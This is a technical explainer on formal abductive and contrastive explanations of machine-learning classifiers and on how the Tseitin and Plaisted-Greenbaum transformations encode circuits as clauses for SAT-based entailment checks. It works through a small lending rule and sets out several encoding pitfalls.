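# Logic-based explanation of machine-learning classifiers: abductive explanations and the Tseitin transformation

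## What a formal explanation of a classifier is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" or "decline". Most classifiers learn their rules from training data, and even their makers often cannot tell from the trained parameters why the model put a given input in a given class. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to supply reasons for such decisions. Its most popular tools estimate which parts of the input mattered, mostly by running the model on altered copies of the input. Formal explanation is stricter. It treats the model as a mathematical function and looks for a small set of feature values that provably forces the decision, whatever values the other features take.

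To get the proof, researchers rewrite the model as logical constraints, fix the chosen feature values, and have a solver search for an input that the model would assign to a different class. If no such input exists, the chosen values force the decision. A careless rewriting can produce an enormous set of constraints. The Tseitin transformation, a standard technique in logic, keeps the set small by introducing new variables for intermediate results. The method requires an exact definition of what the solver should look for.

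### The classifier as a function

A classifier's inputs are described by m features, numbered 1 to m. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, and the feature space contains every combination of those values. The classifier is a function κ (kappa) that assigns one class to each point of the feature space. An instance is a point v = (v1, …, vm) together with its class c = κ(v). The usual definition also requires that κ is not constant, because there is nothing to explain if every input gets the same class.

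One small function is enough to show how the definitions work:

f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3

A lender might approve anyone with a steady income (x1) and no debts (x2), and also anyone with a guarantor (x3). This rule can be written as (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3, where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function. Because it has three yes/no features, a table of eight rows can list its output for every combination.

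| x1 | x2 | x3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance to explain is the last row, (1,1,1) with class 1: an applicant who has everything going for them.

### The logic it takes

The definitions and the solvers share a short vocabulary from propositional logic.

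- A propositional variable stands for a statement that is either true (1) or false (0). Example: x3, "the applicant has a guarantor".
- A literal is a variable or its negation: x3, or ¬x3.
- A clause is an OR of literals: x1 ∨ x3.
- A term is an AND of literals: x1 ∧ x2.
- A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses: (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3), which happens to have the same truth table as f.
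- A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of 0s and 1s makes it true: x1 ∧ ¬x3 is satisfiable (x1 = 1, x3 = 0), while x1 ∧ ¬x1 is not.
- A formula A entails a formula B, written A ⊨ B, if every assignment that makes A true also makes B true: x3 ⊨ f, but x1 does not entail f, because f(1,0,0) = 0.

A entails B exactly when A ∧ ¬B has no satisfying assignment, so a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a CNF formula is satisfiable, can also decide entailment. An entailment check is a single solver call that tests whether certain feature values rule out every other class. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all formulas, but Marques-Silva (2022) reports in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses.

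### Abductive explanations

Take an instance (v, c) and a set X of features. X is a weak abductive explanation if

∀x. (⋀_{i∈X} x_i = v_i) → κ(x) = c

The large ⋀ is an AND over all the features in X. The formula means that for every input x in the feature space, if x agrees with the instance on the features in X, then the model puts x in class c. Features outside X can take any value.

For the lender, X = {3} passes because f is 1 in all four rows of the table with x3 = 1. X = {1,2} passes because f is 1 in both rows with x1 = x2 = 1. X = {1} fails because f is 0 in the row (1,0,0), X = {2} fails because of (0,1,0), and the empty set fails because of any row where f is 0. The remaining sets, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}, pass because they contain 3.

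A weak abductive explanation is called "weak" because it may include features it doesn't need. The set of all features always satisfies the formula, since the only input that agrees with the instance on every feature is the instance itself. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a weak abductive explanation with no proper subset that is also a weak abductive explanation. Of the five sets that satisfy the formula, only {1,2} and {3} are AXps. The income and the clean record are together enough for the lender to approve, and so is the guarantor alone.

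Testing whether a weak explanation with k features is minimal takes k checks, one for each subset with a single feature removed. These are enough because adding a feature to a weak explanation never breaks it, so if any proper subset worked, some subset with just one feature missing would work too. Applying the definition literally would mean checking all 2^k − 1 proper subsets.

Each of the two explanations of the lender's decision is enough to guarantee the outcome, but they have no feature in common, so neither can be *the* inputs behind it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the minimality condition when it describes it as picking out "the inputs the model actually relies on".

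### Contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation answers "Why this class?" Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, added a formal answer to the question "Why not another?", drawing on the observation from social science that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of something else. A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if

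∃x. (⋀_{i∉Y} x_i = v_i) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

This time the features outside Y keep their values, and the formula holds if some change to the features in Y changes the class. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is again a subset-minimal set Y for which the formula holds.

For the applicant (1,1,1), varying the features in Y = {1,3} can change the decision, because x2 stays at 1 and the row (0,1,0) gives 0. Y = {2,3} also works, through (1,0,0). Varying only x3 is not enough, because x1 ∧ x2 still holds. Varying x1, x2 or both is not enough either, because the guarantor (x3) still secures approval. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1,3} and {2,3}, which means this applicant would be refused the loan only after losing the guarantor and at least one of the other two features.

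A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside Y are not a weak abductive explanation, so one entailment check decides both. Abductive and contrastive explanations also determine each other through a hitting-set duality, which the algorithms use. The abductive formula covers every input that matches the explanation, whereas the contrastive formula guarantees only that changing features in Y can produce at least one input with a different class. If a feature has many values, only one of them may change the class.

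Explanations depend on the instance as well as the model. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva explain the same function at (1,0,0), an applicant with an income, some debts and no guarantor, whom the lender turns down. The only abductive explanation there is {2,3}, and the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}. Either clearing the debts or finding a guarantor would be enough to change the decision. The explanations of one instance also don't determine the model. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives an example of a classifier made of three if-then rules that has exactly the lender's four sets, {1,2}, {3}, {1,3} and {2,3}.

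Checking a classifier by eye can lead to mistakes even when its truth table has only sixteen rows. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrated their 2020 definitions with a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a text. The tree predicts "skips" for any long text. For a short text, it predicts "reads" if the discussion thread is new, and otherwise only if the user knows the author. Their instance is a short text in a new thread by a known author, read at work. By inspection, they found one abductive explanation, short and new, and concluded that it was the only one. Short and known author is also an abductive explanation, because the tree predicts "reads" for a short text by a known author whether the thread is new or old. No path through the tree tests just those two features, which may be why the pair is easy to miss. A solver that enumerates explanations would have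 found it.

### Minimal does not mean smallest

Both {1,2} and {3} are abductive explanations of the lender's decision, although {1,2} has twice as many features. An abductive explanation must be subset-minimal, which means only that none of its features is superfluous. A smallest, or cardinality-minimal, explanation has the fewest features of any explanation, and here that is {3}.

According to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), finding a subset-minimal explanation takes one solver call per feature, while finding a smallest one can take exponentially many calls in the worst case. Most work in the field therefore settles for subset-minimal explanations, and "minimal explanation" on its own usually means a subset-minimal one.

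A single decision can have many abductive explanations. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a classifier trained to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes. For one congressman, correctly classified as a Republican, there were 30 different abductive explanations, and the two shortest had nine votes each. Across all the decisions this classifier can make, there were 506 explanations, each with between nine and 13 votes. Even the shortest therefore fix more than half of the input. An abductive explanation contains no redundant votes, but it can still be long.

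*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) notes that the obvious explanation to choose is a shortest one. Two of the congressman's 30 explanations tied for shortest, so length alone does not decide which one he should see. The paper also describes an alternative, formal feature attribution, which weighs each feature by its influence across all the explanations. This method needs many explanations, though a user may have asked for only one.

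### Two origins, several names

The mathematical core of a formal explanation is the prime implicant, which *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) traces to work by W. V. Quine in 1952. A term is an implicant of a Boolean function if it entails the function, and a prime implicant if it no longer does so when any literal is removed. The lender's function has two prime implicants, x1 ∧ x2 and x3. Both are true at (1,1,1), so they are the two abductive explanations for that instance. For a rejected applicant, the explanations come from the prime implicants of the negation ¬f, which are ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3 and ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3. Only the second is true at (1,0,0), and it gives the explanation {2,3}.

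A prime implicant is a property of the whole function. An abductive explanation, the newer notion, is a prime implicant and differs only in that it must also hold of the instance being explained. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes this as a distinction between global and local.

Two research groups independently applied the idea to classifiers. Shih and colleagues at UCLA worked on Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from observed features. They turned each classifier into a decision diagram that makes the same yes/no decisions, then derived prime implicants from the diagram. Their "PI-explanation" is a minimal part of the instance that guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. In their main example, a model decides university admissions from four yes/no features. A student with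 all four in their favour has three PI-explanations: work experience and a good grade average; work experience, a first application and a pass in the entrance exam; and a first application, a pass in the entrance exam and a good grade average.

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues based their approach on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce. They wanted to use general-purpose constraint solvers, partly because a compiled diagram can be exponentially large, and they tested the approach on neural networks. A logical abduction problem has a background theory F, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation E. An explanation is a set S of these hypotheses that is consistent with F and, together with F, entails E. For a classifier, F is the model written as constraints, the hypotheses are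 the instance's feature values, and E is the predicted class.

With Boolean features, the two formulations are equivalent. The consistency condition always holds because the instance is a legitimate input, so its feature values cannot contradict the model. The entailment condition, S ∧ F ⊨ E, is equivalent to S ⊨ (F → E). Since F determines the class of every input, this holds exactly when every way of completing S gets the predicted class, which is the condition Shih and colleagues gave. A minimal S is a prime implicant in both cases. The equivalence depends on each feature having only two values, so that a term either fixes the feature or leaves it out. With more values, a term can also restrict a feature to a few of them, and Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020) show in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* that more than one definition is then possible. Marques-Silva (2024),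 in *Logic-Based Explainability*, regards the two perspectives as equivalent but prefers abduction as the more general framework, because it extends to non-Boolean classifiers and to models that predict numbers.

The different names remained in use after the difference disappeared, mostly because each group paired its own name with related terms. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons" to go with "complete" and "necessary" reasons. The complete reason is the OR of all the sufficient reasons, and a necessary reason exists only if there is exactly one sufficient reason. Ignatiev and his co-authors kept "abductive" to pair with "contrastive", and that pair now seems to be more common.

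Papers use these terms differently. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses "necessary reason" for what others call a contrastive explanation, so the lender's approval of (1,1,1) has no necessary reason in the 2020 sense but two in the 2022 sense. *FAME* (2026), a method for neural networks, uses "abductive explanation" for the weak kind. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) objects to the word "abductive", arguing that abduction in logic was never tied to single data points in the way these explanations are.

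### What the guarantee covers

An abductive explanation holds for every input in the declared feature space that matches it, even if nothing like that input occurred in the data. The congressman's nine votes leave seven others open, which makes 128 possible voting records. The classifier labels all 128 Republican, so the explanation has no error rate or confidence level.

Someone has to declare which values each feature may take, and this choice changes the explanation. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports an experiment on a heart disease dataset in which explanations contained 29.1% of the features on average when the free features could move only a small distance from their actual values. When continuous features could take any value in the range seen in the training data, the figure rose to 61.2% and the average running time more than doubled. Both figures are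 correct for their own input spaces, so an explanation is hard to interpret unless its input space is stated. A wide space may also contain combinations of values that could never occur, which lengthens explanations unnecessarily.

The guarantee covers only the predicted class. With the explanation's features fixed, a model's confidence in "approve" could drop from 99% to 51% without violating the guarantee. To address this gap, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) sets out to explain the model's confidence as well.

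A formal explanation can be correct even when the classifier's decision is wrong. Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, including the mistaken ones. The classifier of congressional votes was 91.0% accurate, and the explanations of its wrong answers are as rigorous as those of its correct ones. Similarly, {3} correctly explains the approval even if the lender's trust in guarantors is bad policy. The explanation can reveal the policy, but a person has to judge it.

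The definition of an abductive explanation depends only on κ, the function from inputs to classes, and not on how the model computes it. One circuit could evaluate the lender's rule as (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3, another as (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3), and a neural network could reproduce the same eight-row truth table with uninterpretable weights. All three have the same explanations at (1,1,1). However, the solver's running time can depend heavily on how the model is encoded as clauses.

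## How the Tseitin transformation turns a circuit into clauses

A SAT solver accepts only CNF, an AND of clauses, but few models come in that form. Rules and decision trees translate more naturally into a circuit, a network of gates in which each gate computes an AND, OR, NOT or XOR of features or other gates' outputs. (XOR, "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.) The lender's rule is a circuit with two gates. The AND gate takes x1 and x2 as inputs, and the OR gate takes x3 and the AND gate's output. The obvious way to turn a circuit into clauses fails on quite small models.

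### The cost of multiplying out

The obvious way to turn a formula into clauses is the classic conversion, as Masina, Spallitta and Sebastiani (2023) call it in *On CNF Conversion for SAT and SMT Enumeration*. It pushes negations inwards until they apply only to variables, then replaces A ∨ (B ∧ C) with (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C) until no AND remains inside an OR. One such replacement turns the lender's rule into only two clauses, (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3).

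Now suppose that a second lender has n rules with two conditions each, and approves anyone who meets both conditions of at least one rule:

(a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (a2 ∧ b2) ∨ … ∨ (an ∧ bn)

Multiplying this out produces one clause for every way of picking one condition from each rule. Two rules give four clauses: a1 ∨ a2, a1 ∨ b2, b1 ∨ a2 and b1 ∨ b2. Each further rule doubles the number, so n rules give 2^n clauses. With 20 rules, the original formula contains each of its 40 features only once, but the result has 1,048,576 clauses of 20 literals each.

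Any CNF that uses only the features needs at least 2^n clauses. There are 2^n applicants who meet exactly one condition of every rule, and the lender refuses them all, so for each one some clause must be false. Suppose the same clause is false for two of them, p and q. They differ on some rule, so say that p meets only a1 and q only b1. The clause cannot mention a1 or b1, because any literal on either feature would be true for p or for q. It therefore stays false if p also meets b1. But p then satisfies the whole first rule and the lender approves, so the CNF gives the wrong answer. Each of the 2^n applicants therefore needs a separate clause.

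*CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar proof for the parity function, which is true when an odd number of its n inputs are true. Flipping any single input changes the result, so every clause must contain all n variables and can exclude only one assignment of values to them. The function therefore needs 2^(n−1) clauses, one for each assignment that makes it false.

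For the second lender, the number of clauses depends on which decision needs explaining. To explain an approval, the solver looks for a refusal, and the negated formula is already a CNF with n clauses, (¬a1 ∨ ¬b1) ∧ … ∧ (¬an ∨ ¬bn). To explain a refusal, it looks for an approval, and the CNF for that has 2^n clauses. Parity needs the same exponential number of clauses in both cases.

### One new variable per gate

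The Tseitin transformation gives each gate an auxiliary variable and adds clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's output. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, compares this to a compiler that breaks the expression x + (2*y + 3) into three instructions, storing 2*y in a temporary variable t1, t1 + 3 in t2 and x + t2 in t3. The transformation uses "if and only if" (↔) where the compiler uses assignment.

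An AND gate with inputs x and y and output variable z has the definition z ↔ (x ∧ y), which consists of two implications. If z is true, then both inputs are true, which gives the clauses ¬z ∨ x and ¬z ∨ y. If both inputs are true, then z is true, which gives z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y. The same method gives the clauses for the other gates.

| Gate | Definition | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| AND | z ↔ (x ∧ y) | (¬z ∨ x), (¬z ∨ y), (z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) |
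| OR | z ↔ (x ∨ y) | (z ∨ ¬x), (z ∨ ¬y), (¬z ∨ x ∨ y) |
| NOT | z ↔ ¬x | (¬z ∨ ¬x), (z ∨ x) |
| XOR | z ↔ (x ⊕ y) | (¬z ∨ x ∨ y), (¬z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y), (z ∨ ¬x ∨ y), (z ∨ x ∨ ¬y) |

An AND or OR gate with k inputs takes k + 1 clauses, one short clause per input and one long clause. An XOR gate with k inputs takes 2^k clauses, so encoders split a wide XOR into a chain of two-input gates.

The clauses for NOT are optional. *A Family of Encodings for Translating Pseudo-Boolean Constraints into SAT* (2011) gives every negation its own variable and two clauses, but the encoder can instead write ¬x wherever the circuit uses the output of a NOT gate with input x. Tseitin's original version, in *On the Complexity of Derivation in Propositional Calculus* (1968), also adds no new variable for negation.

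The gate clauses describe how the circuit works but don't require a particular output. Adding a unit clause, which is a clause with a single literal, sets the output. If o is the variable for the output gate, the unit clause o restricts the search to inputs that make the circuit true, and ¬o restricts it to inputs that make the circuit false.

For the lender with n rules, the n AND gates take 3n clauses, the n-input OR gate takes n + 1, and the unit clause brings the total to 4n + 2. The encoding adds n + 1 auxiliary variables. At n = 20, it has 82 clauses, containing 202 literals in total, and 21 auxiliary variables. Multiplying out instead gives 1,048,576 clauses and almost 21 million literals. With four rules or fewer, multiplying out produces fewer clauses than the Tseitin encoding. At n = 4, it produces 16, compared with 18.

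The encoding of parity shrinks just as much. According to Emdin and colleagues, a chain of XOR gates over n inputs needs at most 4n clauses, so 20 inputs take no more than 80 clauses instead of 524,288. Even a single auxiliary variable reduces the count to 2,048 if it stands for the parity of the first ten inputs, because this leaves two conditions over 11 variables each. Emdin and colleagues also prove that every encoding of parity needs at least 3n − 9 clauses, however many auxiliary variables it uses, so the chain is close to the best possible.

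### The lender's rule in clauses

For (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3, let z name the AND gate and o the OR gate. The definitions are z ↔ (x1 ∧ x2) and o ↔ (z ∨ x3), and they give six clauses:

1. ¬z ∨ x1
2. ¬z ∨ x2
3. z ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2
4. o ∨ ¬z
5. o ∨ ¬x3
6. ¬o ∨ z ∨ x3

The seventh clause is a single literal, either o or ¬o. The applicant (1,1,1) was approved, so to check entailment we use ¬o to search for a refusal.

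Adding the unit clause x3 tests whether the guarantor alone is enough for approval. Clause 5 then requires o to be true, while clause 7 requires it to be false. No assignment satisfies both, so {3} is a weak abductive explanation.

To test {1}, the check adds x1 instead. Since o is false, clause 4 makes z false and clause 5 makes x3 false. Clause 3 then makes x2 false. All the clauses now hold for the refused applicant (1,0,0), so {1} fails. With {1,2}, clause 3 makes z true and clause 4 makes o true, which again contradicts ¬o.

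The solver's answer to the second test also includes z = 0 and o = 0. These are only values computed inside the circuit, so an explanation that treats them as features can be wrong.

The same six clauses serve for approvals and refusals, and only the seventh changes, from o to ¬o. Negating the entire CNF would not have the same effect, because an assignment could satisfy the negated CNF just by giving z a value that violates its definition, whether or not the lender approves the applicant.

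### Three properties and their proofs

Let D(X) be a circuit over the features X, with s gates. Let Z be the set of auxiliary variables, one for each gate, where o is the variable for the output gate. Let G(X,Z) be the AND of all the gate clauses, and let H(X,Z) be G(X,Z) ∧ o.

The first property is that H is linear in the size of the circuit. If every gate has at most two inputs, each gate contributes one auxiliary variable and at most four clauses of at most three literals each, so H has s auxiliary variables and at most 4s + 1 clauses. H also stays linear with wider AND and OR gates if the size of the circuit includes its wires, because a gate with k inputs adds k + 1 clauses with 3k + 1 literals in total. Wide XOR gates break the linear bound unless they are split into smaller gates.

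Size here means the size of the circuit, which can be far smaller than the same function written out as text. Written with AND, OR and NOT, x ⊕ y becomes (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y), which contains each input twice, so a nested chain of XORs doubles in length at every level. In a circuit, each intermediate result appears once and several gates can use it. Masina and colleagues measure formulas as graphs with shared parts for the same reason.

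The second property is that each assignment to the features extends to exactly one assignment to Z that satisfies G. Because a circuit has no loops, we can number its gates so that each one takes inputs only from features and lower-numbered gates. Once the feature values are fixed, so are the inputs of gate 1, and its clauses hold for just one value of its variable, the gate's actual output. That fixes the inputs of gate 2, so its variable also has just one possible value, and the same argument applies to each gate in turn, up to the output gate. At (1,1,0), for example, the only values that satisfy the lender's six clauses are z = 1 and o = 1.

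The third property is that ∃Z. H(X,Z) is equivalent to D(X). The expression ∃Z. H(X,Z) is true for an input if some choice of values for the auxiliary variables satisfies H. By the second property, exactly one choice satisfies G for any input x, and in that choice o equals D(x). If D(x) = 1, this choice also satisfies the unit clause o, so it satisfies H. If D(x) = 0, it violates the unit clause, so no choice satisfies H. With ¬o as the unit clause, the same argument gives the negation of D.

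de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang (2025), in *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF*, state the same equivalence, but the formula they print contains only the gate clauses. The unit clause is essential. Without it, ∃Z. H(X,Z) would be true for every input, because every input has an extension that satisfies the gate clauses.

### Stronger than "equisatisfiable"

Papers often describe the encoding as equisatisfiable with the original formula, meaning that either both are satisfiable or neither is. This is correct, but equisatisfiability is a weak property. The lender's rule is equisatisfiable with ¬x3, since both have at least one satisfying assignment. However, a solver given ¬x3 instead of the rule would derive that nobody with a guarantor can get a loan.

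An entailment check adds feature values to the encoding before calling the solver, so the encoding must stay correct whichever values are added. Equisatisfiability does not ensure this, but the third property does. If two formulas agree on every input, they still agree after some features are fixed, so H together with the fixed values is satisfiable exactly when some input with those values makes the circuit true. Masina and colleagues point out that the encoding has this stronger property.

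H is generally not equivalent to D in the ordinary sense, because H contains variables that D does not. *SAT Techniques for Lexicographic Path Orders* observes that a tautology, a formula that is always true, may stop being one after the transformation. For instance, x1 ∨ ¬x1 is always true, but its encoding is false whenever o is false.

The second property also preserves the number of satisfying assignments, since each input that makes the circuit true corresponds to exactly one solution of H. Solvers that count solutions depend on this. *Algorithmic Aspects of Todas Theorem* (2025) uses it to add the encoding of a hash function to a counting problem without changing the count. An undefined auxiliary variable would double the count. The same property lets de Colnet and colleagues remove the auxiliary variables efficiently from a compiled circuit.

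### Plaisted and Greenbaum's one-sided variant

A solver that only has to find one solution does not need many of the clauses. Greenbaum and Plaisted (1986), in *A structure-preserving clause form translation*, introduced a variant that often keeps only one of the two implications in each definition. *Efficient Encodings of Conditional Cardinality Constraints* (2018) describes the variant's output as essentially a subset of Tseitin's clauses.

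The polarity of the subformula that the gate computes determines which implication stays. A subformula occurs positively if it lies under an even number of negations, including zero, and negatively if the number is odd. Asserting ¬o instead of o adds one negation around the whole formula and so reverses every polarity. In the rules below, φ is the subformula and z is its name.

| φ occurs | Implication kept | Clauses if φ is x ∧ y | Clauses if φ is x ∨ y |
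|---|---|---|---|
| only positively | z → φ | (¬z ∨ x), (¬z ∨ y) | (¬z ∨ x ∨ y) |
| only negatively | φ → z | (z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) | (z ∨ ¬x), (z ∨ ¬y) |
| both ways | z ↔ φ | all three | all three |

For the lender with n rules, a search for approvals now takes 2n clauses for the AND gates, one for the OR gate and one unit clause, for a total of 2n + 2 instead of 4n + 2. With 20 rules, that is 42 clauses instead of 82. The saving is much smaller for a circuit made of XOR gates, because the inputs of an XOR occur with both polarities, so the gates that compute them need their full definitions.

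The third property still holds in this variant. If the circuit is true for some input, giving each auxiliary variable the value its gate computes satisfies all the clauses, since the variant only removes clauses. The lender's rule illustrates the other direction. With o asserted, the remaining clauses are ¬o ∨ z ∨ x3, ¬z ∨ x1 and ¬z ∨ x2. Since o is true, either x3 or z is true, and if z is true then so are x1 and x2, so in both cases the rule approves the applicant. In a larger circuit, the same reasoning runs from the output gate down to the features.

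The one-sided encoding does not guarantee a unique extension. At (1,1,1) the guarantor already secures approval, so z can be true or false without violating any of the three clauses. *Model Counting in Product Configuration* (Kübler, Zengler and Küchlin, 2010) makes this point using the same formula with different letters. The original formula and the full encoding both have five satisfying assignments, but the one-sided encoding has six.

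The error grows with the formula. If the lender has n rules and an applicant meets every condition, setting any non-empty subset of the AND gates' variables to true satisfies the one-sided encoding, so this one applicant produces 2^n − 1 solutions. Over all applicants, the full encoding has 4^n − 3^n solutions and the one-sided encoding has 5^n − 4^n, which is about 86 times as many at n = 20.

The full encoding works with either unit clause, so one set of gate clauses can explain both approvals and refusals. The one-sided clauses work only with the unit clause they were chosen for. Suppose someone takes the three clauses above, which were chosen for o, and adds ¬o and x3 to test whether having a guarantor ensures approval. The solver can satisfy every clause by setting z to false, so it reports a refusal that the lender would never issue. Every set of features would fail this test, even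 the complete set, which is always a weak explanation. An encoder who wants the smaller encoding therefore has to generate separate clauses for each class.

The smaller encoding can be better, however, when a solver has to list solutions compactly. Masina and colleagues found that Tseitin's two-way definitions prevent solvers from producing short partial assignments. By pushing negations inwards before using the one-sided variant, they reduced both the number of assignments and the running time, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

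### What "linear" does not promise

The size of the CNF grows linearly with the size of the circuit, so a large circuit still produces a large CNF. The truth table of a model with 40 yes/no features has about a trillion rows, and adding a variable for each gate doesn't shrink a circuit built from it row by row. Many classifiers also aren't defined as circuits of AND and OR gates. A random forest, for example, counts votes, so the encoder first has to express the count as a cardinality constraint.

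Linear growth can also be wasteful when a formula is already in CNF. *Algorithmic Aspects of Todas Theorem* uses K copies of a formula with W clauses. Converting everything at the end would add K(W + 1) variables and at least twice as many clauses, so the construction keeps the existing clauses and applies the Tseitin encoding only to the hash functions.

The smallest encoding is not necessarily the fastest. Emdin and colleagues cite Steven Prestwich's experiments on a parity-learning problem, where local-search solvers worked best with ten auxiliary variables. They also note that people usually find a good encoding by trial and error.

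Kübler and colleagues found that the conversion can make a large difference when they counted the valid configurations of Mercedes-Benz cars. They compared their own counter, which works on the original formulas, with two programs that received Tseitin encodings. On a model with about 4,900 variables and 10,300 clauses, one of those programs finished in 0.05 seconds, while theirs took 2.57. On a model with about 10,600 variables and 46,000 clauses, only about four and a half times as many clauses as in the smaller model, theirs took a little over two hours and neither of the other programs had finished after six. Counting is harder than finding one solution, and these programs are from 2010, so these times are weak evidence of how long an entailment check would take today.

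Some small sets of clauses also provably take most SAT solvers a long time. These solvers in effect use resolution, a rule that combines A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x into A ∨ B. To show that a formula has no solution, they in effect have to build a resolution proof, so they need at least as many steps as the shortest proof. Hirsch's lecture notes in *Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) include a proof that for one family of contradictory formulas, even the shortest resolution proofs are exponentially long. Each formula is based on a graph, with one variable per edge, and specifies whether the number of true edges at each vertex must be odd or even. The required numbers add up to an odd total, which is impossible because adding them counts every true edge twice, once at each end. If each vertex has at most four edges, it needs at most eight clauses, so the formula stays small even when its shortest proof is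 very long.

These formulas, known as Tseitin formulas, come from the same 1968 paper as the encoding. Tseitin wanted to know how the length of a proof depends on the rules allowed, and he needed a way to turn formulas into clauses without making them much longer. One of the rules allows a proof to introduce a new variable defined in terms of existing ones, much as the encoding does for a gate. He showed that for some graphs, proofs using this rule are superpolynomially shorter than proofs in regular resolution, a restricted form of resolution.

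## Why added variables can corrupt explanations, and how to prevent it

An explanation should mention only features, but the solver works on clauses that also contain auxiliary variables. These variables are harmless when the solver only searches for a counterexample. But if a program treats the clauses as a description of the class and computes their prime implicants, it misses some explanations and includes unnecessary features in others.

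### Searching for a counterexample is safe

Let t be a term that fixes some features at their values in the instance, and let c be the predicted class. Enc(κ ≠ c) is an encoding of the statement that the model predicts some other class. It contains the feature variables X and a set Z of auxiliary variables. Every entailment check relies on this fact:

t entails class c exactly when t ∧ Enc(κ ≠ c) is unsatisfiable.

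The proof has four steps:

1. By definition, t entails c exactly when no input satisfies both t and κ ≠ c.
2. An input belongs to another class exactly when some choice of values for Z satisfies the encoding. So κ ≠ c is equivalent to ∃Z. Enc(κ ≠ c), and the formula to test is t ∧ ∃Z. Enc(κ ≠ c).
3. No variable from Z occurs in t, so the quantifier can move past it, which gives ∃Z. (t ∧ Enc(κ ≠ c)).
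4. This formula is satisfiable exactly when t ∧ Enc(κ ≠ c) is, because a SAT solver looks for values of X and Z together anyway.

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument for random forests, which predict by majority vote among decision trees. Its encoding has a variable y_i for each tree, with clauses that let y_i be true only if tree i votes against the predicted class. A cardinality constraint then requires more than half of the y_i to be true, and writing it as clauses takes further auxiliary variables. The quantifier moves past t in the same way however many variables the encoding adds.

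In practice, the second step can go wrong. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), every input must have at least one choice of auxiliary values that satisfies the clauses and gives the correct class, and no choice that satisfies them and gives a wrong class. The solver certifies feature sets that don't guarantee the class if the encoding misses a real counterexample, and rejects sets that do guarantee it if the encoding admits a false one.

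Audemard and colleagues' formula misses counterexamples when the number of trees is even. Their forests predict class 1 only if more than half of the trees vote for it, so a tie gives class 0. A tie should therefore count as a counterexample to a prediction of 1, but the constraint requires more than half of the trees to vote against class 1. Suppose a forest has two trees, which output x1 and x2. The forest computes x1 ∧ x2, so fixing x1 = 1 does not guarantee class 1. But once x1 is fixed, only the second tree can vote against class 1, and one vote is not more than half of two. The solver finds no counterexample and wrongly certifies {1} as an explanation. Requiring at least half of the votes fixes the error. The paper reports detailed results for two forests, with 25 and 85 trees, so neither can have a tie.

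### One-sided clauses with the wrong unit clause

False counterexamples are typical of the one-sided encoding. If someone uses the lender's one-sided clauses for o but asserts ¬o instead of o, the solver can report a refusal for any applicant, so no set of features ever passes the check.

The same thing happens with any circuit. Each one-sided clause contains a literal of the gate it defines, ¬z if it comes from z → φ and z if it comes from φ → z. Making all these literals true satisfies every one-sided clause, whatever the features are. For the output gate this literal is ¬o, so the mistaken unit clause is satisfied too. Gates that need both directions can take their actual values. The forest encoding has the same weakness, since setting every y_i to false satisfies all the clauses for the trees. Only the majority constraint forces some of the y_i to be true. Reversing that constraint to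 encode the opposite class, without also replacing the trees' clauses, would produce a formula that is always satisfiable.

This error is easy to overlook because the program still returns an answer. The usual deletion algorithm tries to drop one feature at a time and keeps any feature whose removal allows a counterexample. Because a false counterexample is always available, the algorithm keeps every feature and returns the whole instance. The whole instance guarantees the prediction, so a user might conclude that the model needs all its inputs.

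Two quick tests help catch encoding errors. First, when every feature is fixed at its value in the instance, the formula must be unsatisfiable. A formula with a polarity error fails this test. Second, when every feature is fixed at its value in an input from another class, the formula must be satisfiable. The formula for the two-tree forest fails this test at (1,0), where the forest's vote is tied.

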